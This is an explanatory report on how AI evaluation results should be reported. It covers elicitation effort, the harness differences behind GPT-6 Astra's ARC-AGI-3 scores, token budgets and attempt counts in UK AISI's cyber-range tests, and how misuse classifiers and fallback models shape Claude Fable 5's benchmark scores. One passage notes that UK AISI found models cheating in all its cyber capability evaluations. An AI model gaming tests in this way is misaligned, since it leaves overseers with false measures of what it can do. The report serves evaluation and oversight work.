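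In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. Elicitation is probably harder on tasks like this. A scaffold developer can test a change on a hundred automatically scored tasks overnight, but needs a person to read every new evaluation design. If evaluators therefore tune their scaffolds less, failures on these tasks will be weaker evidence that the models can't do them.

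Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily give readers more evidence. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

### Putting numbers on effort

Readers learn very little from the statement "We made a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities." Evaluators can be more specific in several ways, each with its own weakness.

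Working time is the easiest measure of elicitation effort to report. The two to three engineer-weeks in METR's original paper measure tuning effort. The one to two weeks that a horizon evaluation takes now also include waiting for runs and repairing broken infrastructure. The ten business days with Opus 5.5 show how long METR had access, not how many people worked on elicitation. Even an accurate count of hours leaves out skill, since an engineer who knows a model family well may achieve more in a day than a newcomer does in two weeks.

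The number of scaffolds and prompts the evaluators tried gives some idea of how widely they searched. Twenty rewordings of one prompt are a much narrower search than four scaffolds with different designs, so the report should describe the variants as well as count them. It should also give the scores of the variants the evaluators rejected. If all the variants scored within two points of each other, the choice of scaffold probably mattered little for that model, at least among designs like the ones tried.

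The gain from each round of tuning is more informative, because it shows whether further work was still improving the results. Suppose the invented study had reported: "Two engineers spent three weeks and tried five scaffolds. On 20 development tasks, M's success rate rose from 20% to 35%, then to 40%, and stayed at 40% in the last round. On 50 other tasks, the final scaffold scored 38%." A reader would learn that the original 20% was far too low and that the easy improvements had run out.

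The 38% score on held-out tasks is an important check because those tasks played no part in the tuning. If an evaluator tries many scaffolds on the same few tasks and reports the best score, some of the gain will be luck. A held-out score of 22% would have meant that most of the improvement did not carry over.

Percentage points also depend on the test, since the same improvement might add eight points on easy tasks but one on hard ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* instead expresses gains as the equivalent increase in training compute, as UK AISI's estimate in the first section does. This makes gains on different tests easier to compare, but it requires knowing how performance on the test depends on training compute, which outsiders often don't know for a commercial model.

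### Can a report prove that the effort was enough?

No report can prove that nobody will get better results from the model. When tuning stops producing gains, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may just have run out of ideas. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes some ordinary ways even further training could fail to bring out an ability. For example, training a model to imitate human solutions may hold it back if it would do better with a strategy that no human would use.

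In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare, rather than prove, that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they don't expect another team to improve much on their test score. The declaration's reliability depends on what the evaluators know, but unlike a vague claim of serious effort, it can be shown to be wrong. METR suggests checking it afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing projections with what the model later achieves.

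A decision may also not require proof. METR carried out its 2024 experiment to help evaluators choose a safety margin, an allowance for what later elicitation might add. In the hypothetical laboratory test from the first section, human novices score 60%. If a model scores 20% after a documented effort, later elicitation would have to add 40 points to match the novices. That is more than METR's scaffolding and OpenAI's post-training combined added to GPT-4, and more than the largest difference between scaffolds that Starace found. Those gains come from other models and other tasks, so they don't rule out a jump of 40 points, but they make it look unlikely. If the model scores 50%, an ordinary change of scaffold could close the gap, and the evaluators would need much better evidence before saying the capability was absent.

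## Scaffold and tools: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same set of tasks. ARC Prize calls the two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. They differ mainly in what the model can remember from one step to the next.

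### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with one action, such as a key press or a click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by experiment. Later levels of a game build on lessons from earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the environments and keeps the rest hidden. Both Astra scores come from the 55 in the semi-private set.

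ARC Prize describes all the environments as solvable by humans. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each environment, which qualified only if at least two of them completed it. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public environments.

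The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If the human baseline for a level (roughly the median among people who completed it) is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize averages these scores within each environment, giving later levels more weight, and then across environments. Forgetting is therefore expensive, since a model that has to repeat an experiment pays for it in actions. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

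### What happens between two actions

Suppose on turn 10 Astra infers that a block moves only while a switch is on, then replies "press up". On turn 11 it needs that rule about the switch.

In the Standard harness, Astra has a record of the switch only if it mentioned the switch in its reply, because its private reasoning does not carry over to the next turn. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* tells the model to win the game and adds that its whole reply will carry over. In July, OpenAI described a further limit in ARC Prize's official harness, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so only about 42 grids fit. Some levels take people around 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it. ARC Prize may have changed this limit by September.

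In the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning from turn 10 stays in the conversation. When the conversation grows too long, OpenAI's servers compact it instead of cutting off the beginning. According to OpenAI's documentation, compaction produces an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. People can't read this item, so outsiders can't check what information the model retained. This is easier to check in the Standard harness, where ARC Prize could read Astra's notes and found that the model had invented a compact shorthand for object positions, rules and planned moves.

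ARC Prize ran Astra once in each harness at each of six settings for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are the highest in each column and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, scores differ by 36 to 81 points between the two harnesses. Extra spending doesn't explain this gap, because the Provider Adapter run cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

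Astra did worse in the Standard harness at low effort than with no reasoning effort at all. This could be chance, since each score comes from a single run. Another possible explanation is that Astra, when it can't reason privately, does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The table doesn't separate retained reasoning's contribution to the gain from compaction's, because ARC Prize turned both on together. With effort set to none, there is presumably little private reasoning to retain, so compaction may account for much of the gain in that row.

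### OpenAI's reading and ARC Prize's

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. OpenAI had argued for its choice of harness five weeks earlier, when discussing GPT-5.6 Sol. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and both ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. A harness that deletes the reasoning after every action therefore tests the model under conditions that users of those products never encounter. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't design either setting for ARC-AGI-3, and any API customer can use both.

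This is a strong argument, and "saturates" is a fair description of Astra with those settings. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, and at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize measured the 99.9% score itself and accepts it, and now publishes results from both harnesses. OpenAI's launch prompted claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, but ARC Prize disagrees that this follows from the score. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It does not claim this for Astra, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

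ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness. Every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games, and has to decide what to write down. If each provider supplied its own memory system, a higher score might reflect better engineering around the model rather than a better model. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should not need such help.

The concern about special scaffolds in *ARC-AGI-3* comes partly from early tests of a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three public environments. The harness let a model run Python code to search its own history of moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0.0% on another. The paper concludes that gains from a specially built harness do not carry over to unseen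 games. However, neither of these environments was among the three that the researchers had worked with, which suggests that the harness's benefits are very uneven rather than confined to familiar games.

A common scaffold does not necessarily treat every model equally, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the scaffold deletes it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general API settings are acceptable but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. He granted that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

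### Comparing models and measuring a system

Readers need scores from a common scaffold to judge whether Astra is better than Sol, and a score from the best available scaffold to judge what Astra can do when a competent person sets it up. If a report gives only the score, they can't make either judgment because they can't tell which kind of scaffold produced it.

OpenAI's results table lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness; the other two scores come from ARC Prize's. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. It makes Astra look 92 points better than Sol, but in ARC Prize's harness the improvement is 55 points (if ARC Prize did not change the harness between the two tests). The other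 37 points come from the Provider Adapter.

Rankings can change too. In July, The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% in OpenAI's harness beat Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public environments, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses only semi-private ones. Sol's official score on the semi-private set was 7.8%. If OpenAI's settings roughly tripled that score, as they did on the public set, Sol would reach about 22% and stay behind Opus 5. If they added 25 points, as they also did on the public set, Sol would reach about 33% and move ahead. Opus 5 might also do better with a different scaffold, so the July figures don't establish which model was ahead.

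Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5. If that result holds on the hidden environments, Opus 5 and Astra score about the same in their best scaffolds, though they are more than 30 points apart in ARC Prize's. The choice of environments matters a great deal, because ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on the public ones simply by replaying human moves.

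A ranking could flip on more ordinary tasks as well. In Starace's comparison, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points and GPT-5.5's by no more than six. If, hypothetically, Opus 4.7 scored between 45% and 73% and GPT-5.5 between 58% and 64%, Opus 4.7 would be nine points ahead with each model in its best scaffold, but at least 13 points behind in the scaffold that suited Opus 4.7 worst. With differences that large, a ranking from one scaffold is weak evidence of the order in another, unless the gap between the models is larger still.

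Which Astra score transfers to a user depends on how they run the model. TNW argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. That seems too strict, since OpenAI sells the two settings with the model and uses them in its own products. The Provider Adapter result is the closer match for customers who turn them on. A company whose software discards Astra's reasoning should expect results closer to the Standard one, at least on long tasks where the model has to learn as it goes. When Astra can answer a question in one reply, it has no earlier reasoning to carry over, so the choice between these harnesses should hardly matter.

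Neither score covers Astra with tools. ARC Prize also tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. The joint performance is the relevant measure for judging what an attacker could do, since an attacker would be able to run code.

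### Describing a scaffold

A few sentences in a report can cover what a reader needs:

- Name and version. ARC Prize planned in March to use no harness for official scores, and by September it had two. A label such as "official harness" is therefore not enough without a date or a version of the code. Small rules can matter as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* explains that the software retries an invalid structured reply, where another harness might count it as a failure.
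- Tools. The report should list them, or state that there were none. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default and promises to declare any tool it turns on.
- Internet access. This deserves its own line because searches can leak a test as well as help a model cheat on it. ARC Prize keeps web search off to stop the hidden games from getting out.
- Memory handling. The report should state what the model keeps between steps, and the length at which the scaffold starts to cut or summarise. For Astra this detail alone was worth at least 36 points.
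- Designer and tuning tasks. Readers need to know whether the developer, the evaluator or someone else built the scaffold, which tasks they used to improve it, and whether they kept those tasks out of the test, as METR does.

A complete description for Astra could read: "At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long histories. The model had no code execution or web search. It scored 54.8% at the same effort in the Standard harness."

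A general testing policy can't replace such a description. ARC Prize's policy, for example, limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000.

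## Compute budget and number of attempts: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

In April 2026, UK AISI announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and finished the attack in three. It would probably not have finished in any of them with a tenth of the tokens, and it would more likely than not have failed if it had been given only one attempt.

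### The test and its results

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a practice network that people or programs can attack safely. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. The model starts with access to the network.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the simulated network as easier to attack than a real target because nobody defends it, it lacks common security software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks where an attacker already had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

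In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Every attempt below had a limit of 100 million tokens. The last column shows the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each count.

| Model | Published | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
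| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the early checkpoint, which Anthropic had used internally. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme, received the stronger checkpoint. Epoch AI calls this the "April" version, although UK AISI's April post is about the early one. The stronger checkpoint's result, 6 of 10, is the better starting point for judging what participants could do with the model.

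### Three successes against six

The newer checkpoint finished twice as many attempts as the early one, but ten attempts each are too few to show that it is better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. There were nine successes in 20 attempts. If chance alone had divided them, the probability that exactly three would fall to the early checkpoint is

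C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 0.15

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding the even more lopsided splits gives 0.185, and counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles that to 0.37. Two identical models would therefore produce a gap like this more than a third of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

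The same calculation applies to the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5, so these counts don't establish a ranking between them either.

UK AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the early checkpoint had never finished it. This comparison is also weak by itself (*p* is 0.21 if the early checkpoint had ten attempts too), but it favors the newer checkpoint as well. An improvement is likely, though its size is very uncertain.

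Small numbers of attempts are also a problem when a model never succeeds. A model with a 30% chance per attempt would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. UK AISI gave several older models only five attempts at 100 million tokens, so their failures don't rule out a fairly high success rate.

The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attempts. The early checkpoint averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the early checkpoint's three finished attempts presumably account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Its unfinished attempts therefore averaged only slightly more steps than Opus 4.6 did overall, and the six-step gap comes largely from the three finished ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of simulated networks, also found high variance between runs, which an average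 can hide when individual results aren't reported.

### How success grows with tokens

UK AISI had looked at the effect of token limits a month before the Mythos Preview results. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, it worked with the security company Irregular and gave models far larger budgets than usual on smaller, self-contained hacking tasks. Inference scaling is the improvement in performance that comes from letting a finished model use more compute on a task. UK AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

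success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so the slope *b* is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. On the same line, the model would score about 17% at 10 million tokens and 35% at 100 million. It would need 1.25 billion tokens to reach 55%, a further gain of 25 points.

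The average hides some abrupt changes on individual tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved by no model until the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A follow-up in July, UK AISI's study of test-time compute, offers an explanation. For each task, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its tokens with the time a skilled human would need. The relationship was roughly

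tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α

with α between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. It follows that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The Last Ones is a long task, and no model that UK AISI had tested by July could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If UK AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, it would have reported that no model finished the task, including the checkpoint that finished it in six out of ten attempts with the larger budget.

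Token limits change time horizons too. The best models' 80% time horizon on UK AISI's smaller tasks was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was around 60% steeper at the higher limit. If a time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would shorten the doubling time to about three months.

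UK AISI still uses the lower limit for trends because, without it, recent models succeed so often that their horizons become impossible to calculate. The lower limit keeps results comparable over time, but UK AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

Larger token budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained when the budget rose from the usual published level to a much larger one. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 12 points on average. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens improved them by only 0.3 points. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Gains on hacking tasks are therefore a poor guide to gains on medical advice.

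### Was performance still rising?

In April, UK AISI reported that the early checkpoint was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. In June, McFadyen and colleagues reported that the newer checkpoint levelled off before that limit, at a high but not perfect average score across five runs.

Their definition of levelling off matters here. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

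growth at the limit = (score at 100M − score at 50M) / log₁₀(2)

This gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below one point weak. Five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps, so one extra step in a single run adds about 0.6 points to the average. If that step comes in the second half of the budget, when token use doubles, the growth rate is 0.6 / log₁₀(2), or about two points, which is above the threshold. The newer checkpoint can therefore have levelled off only if none of its five runs gained a step in that half.

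This could easily happen when some runs have finished and the rest are stuck. It does not rule out that a sixth run would have made progress after 50 million tokens, or that a better scaffold would have helped the stuck runs continue. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones, and three were still improving at the limit. In its May post, UK AISI still expected performance to improve beyond 100 million tokens.

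### What a curve adds

In METR's notation from the first section, a score at a fixed budget gives *s*(*x*) at one value of *x*, but readers often care about another. If a report gives only a model's success rate at 100 million tokens, that rate is probably an upper bound for a petty criminal who can afford 5 million tokens per target and a lower bound for a government that can afford a billion. Readers can't tell from that one rate how much it would change at either budget.

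The whole curve up to 100 million tokens shows the criminal's success rate at 5 million. It doesn't show the government's, but its last part shows whether a budget above 100 million is likely to matter. The curve also stays useful when token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the success rate for the same amount of money is ten times further along the horizontal axis.

Curves also make model comparisons less misleading, because newer models usually gain more from extra tokens. In UK AISI's tests, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. A comparison at 2.5 million tokens would have missed most of its advantage over a model that gained little from the extra tokens.

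A curve still applies only to one model in one scaffold. A successor's curve may have a different shape, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The high-token end of a curve also tends to have the fewest runs, because those runs cost the most. In UK AISI's April chart, three of the models have 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five each beyond that. A bend in one of those curves just after 10 million tokens could come from the drop in runs rather than the extra tokens.

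### Repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 45 attempts, it reaches 90%. A report that a model "succeeds only 5% of the time" might therefore falsely reassure readers.

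This calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent, which is a reasonable assumption on a range where the model starts afresh each time. On a real network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the next 19. The Last Ones has no defenders, so we can't tell from its results how much this would reduce an attacker's chances.

The formula can also fail for a success rate averaged over different tasks. Suppose a model scores 5% on 100 tasks because it always solves five of them and never solves the rest. With 20 attempts at each task, it would still score 5%. If it had a 5% chance on every task, 20 attempts at each would solve about 64 of them. Readers need the results for each task to know which case is closer to the truth.

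The number of attempts is hard to interpret without the budget for each. One attempt with 100 million tokens uses the same total as ten attempts with 10 million, but UK AISI's evidence suggests that none of the ten shorter attempts would finish The Last Ones. By contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget of 5 million tokens into ten attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting began to help only when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. The extra compute behind the o3 preview's higher ARC-AGI-1 score also went into more attempts, so the score is little evidence of what longer attempts would have achieved.

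Irregular has proposed combining budget and attempts in one measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run on its smaller tasks cost around $10. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $200. Both organisations found that cost per success first falls as the token limit rises, because more attempts succeed, and later increases because attempts that won't succeed run for longer. The lowest cost per success is useful to someone deciding whether an attack or a piece of work is worth paying for, but the token limit that produces it isn't necessarily the one with the highest success rate.

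### Reporting the budget

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that describe evaluations on the benchmarks they used, including papers, model reports and leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% did not give a token limit and 56% did not give the number of runs per task.

A token limit is the most useful single figure, provided the report explains which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens, whereas some published limits cover only output. An agent that rereads a long history at every step can use far more input than output, so a limit of a million output tokens may allow a much longer run than a limit of a million tokens in total. Time limits are harder to transfer because they depend on server speed, but a report should give them if they ended any runs. It should also date any costs, since prices change.

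The report should give the number of attempts per task, the number that succeeded, and how the evaluators combined the results. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds suits questions about attackers, while averaging over first answers suits companies that need the first answer to be right. Multiple submissions within one run also count as attempts, and it matters whether the model was told that its answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and nine without it. Readers also need to know how the evaluators checked the successes, because UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

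The stopping rule can bias a result even when the report gives the correct number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator repeats a task until the model succeeds, then reports one success out of the number of attempts made. If the true chance of success is 5%, the rates reported this way will average about 16%, because early successes produce very high figures. Fixing the number of attempts in advance, for example at ten, avoids this bias.

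More careful stopping rules can save money without distorting the result much. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps testing where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper on the method, reports that it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings while the overall conclusions stayed the same. The method is more conservative with weak models, for which a rare success matters most. An evaluator who uses such a rule should publish it along with the number of attempts on each task, because some tasks will get many more attempts than others.

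The rules for ending a run also matter. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times. This rule ended 94% of the FrontierMath runs without feedback, and only 6% used up their 10 million tokens. Readers who saw only the token limit would think the models had used much more compute than they did.

Finally, the report should give the gain from the last doubling of the budget and the number of runs used to measure it. "Still rising" could mean a gain of half a point or ten points per doubling, and a reader with twice the evaluator's budget would expect very different results in each case.

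## Safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only for vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse, mainly in hacking and biology. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in about a fifth of Fable's attempts, so Fable's score partly reflects the older model's performance.

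### What separates the two

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model), and work on building frontier language models. For hacking, a probe first reads the model's internal activity on all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

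What happens next depends on how the user reached Fable. In Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to the most recent Claude Opus model, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic's Messages API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to fallback. Some other Anthropic interfaces always fall back. A researcher who tests Fable through the API with default settings will therefore record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer from Opus.

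Mythos 5 lacks the extra blocks, but Anthropic gave it the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so it isn't a helpful-only model. Models with this training tend to refuse in some of Anthropic's automated biology tests, so Anthropic ran those tests on a separate helpful-only version. The June results therefore come from at least three systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appeared on 1 September and keeps the same division. However, it uses "Mythos 5.1" for several configurations, so readers can't tell from the name alone which safeguards were on. One passage describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, and another describes it as having more permissive ones. Anthropic ran the hacking tests with safeguards off, but ran one test of the model's behaviour with every classifier on except those for hacking.

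The two documents report results from these versions:

| Test | June (version 5) | September (version 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mythos, safeguards off | Mythos, safeguards off |
| Expert red teaming in biology and chemistry | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Earlier helpful-only version for several scores |
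| Automated tests on novel biological design | Final Mythos | Final Mythos |
| Terminal-Bench | Both | Both |
| HealthBench | Mythos | Fable, with fallback |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Fable | Fable |

The September summary table omits most of this. It puts Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single column and gives separate scores only for Terminal-Bench. The September document first states that all the biology tests used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but later states that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The later statement is more specific and probably correct.

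### Refusals, blocks and substitutes

Safeguards can change a score in several ways. The model may refuse because of its training, a classifier may block the request, or another model may finish the task. For the classifiers, it helps to split the score into two parts. If a classifier triggers on a share *r* of the tasks, then

score = (1 − *r*) × *u* + *r* × *v*

where *u* is the success rate on the other tasks and *v* is the success rate on the tasks that triggered it. With safeguards off, *v* is the tested model's own success rate on those tasks. If the classifier blocks them, *v* is zero. With fallback, *v* depends mostly on the substitute.

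Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifier triggers on 20 of them. The tested model could solve 80% of the tasks in each group, and the substitute model could solve 50% of the 20. The same weights would score 80% with safeguards off, 74% with fallback and 64% with blocking. An evaluator who dropped the 20 tasks would get 80% again, but only because this example assumes the model is equally good at both groups. If the classifier mostly triggered on the hardest tasks, dropping them would make the model look better than it is.

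Anthropic used more than one of these methods in September. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, it gave Fable a zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and data tasks, a substitute model partly or fully completed 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and Anthropic counted another four as failures because the classifiers had ended them.

Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% on Toolathlon, below Mythos 5 (79.3%) and Opus 5 (80.6%), both of which Anthropic had tested without classifiers. These scores don't show whether Fable 5.1 itself is better or worse than the other two, because safeguards affected 15 of its attempts, and a substitute model made 11 of those. The 77.8% score represents 252 successes. If the substitute failed all 11 attempts and Fable 5.1 would have succeeded on all 15, its score without safeguards would be 82.4%. If the substitute succeeded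 on all 11 and Fable 5.1 would have failed all 15, its score would be 74.4%. Both other models' scores fall within that range.

On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1% without them. Safeguards usually lower a score, so they are unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's lead. However, a two-point gap on 133 questions could easily be chance.

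### Whose score is it with fallback?

A score that Anthropic reports "with fallback" comes from a combination of models, in which one starts each task and another takes over if a classifier triggers. A published benchmark entry with this label presumably means the same thing, but API users have to turn fallback on and can choose the substitute. The entry should therefore name the substitute and give the share of attempts in which it took over.

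Anthropic gives both for Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Fable and Mythos did equally well on the other attempts, the whole 3.7-point gap comes from the attempts where the classifier triggered. Those attempts must then have scored about 18 points lower than Mythos would have on them (3.7 / 0.209). Yet Opus 4.8 by itself scored 82.7% on the full benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos.

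The classifiers may have triggered mainly on tasks where Mythos is much better than Opus. Opus may also do worse when it continues another model's unfinished work. The 3.7-point gap could also be due to chance, because with only about 445 attempts per model, its margin of error is roughly 4.5 points. Separate scores for attempts with and without fallback would help distinguish these explanations.

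The share of attempts involving the substitute can also mislead readers about how much work it did. In September, Anthropic compared several ways of running Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but under 1% of all turns. Neither figure shows how much Opus changed the score, because a single turn might settle an important decision or just list some files. Anthropic recommends using these results only to compare the ways of running the model, not as absolute measures of performance.

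For hacking, Anthropic gives no capability scores for Fable. It instead plausibly infers that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers trigger so consistently in these tests. On ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 stages a model reaches in exploiting a browser flaw, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. If Opus took over at that point, it would start from the stronger model's progress and might get further than it would alone.

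The fallback model can also change while Fable 5's weights stay the same. In June, Fable 5's fallback was Opus 4.8 for every topic. By September, Anthropic was using Opus 5 for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for hacking. A second test of the same Fable 5 snapshot could therefore give a different score on biology tasks, even though the snapshot identifier would be the same.

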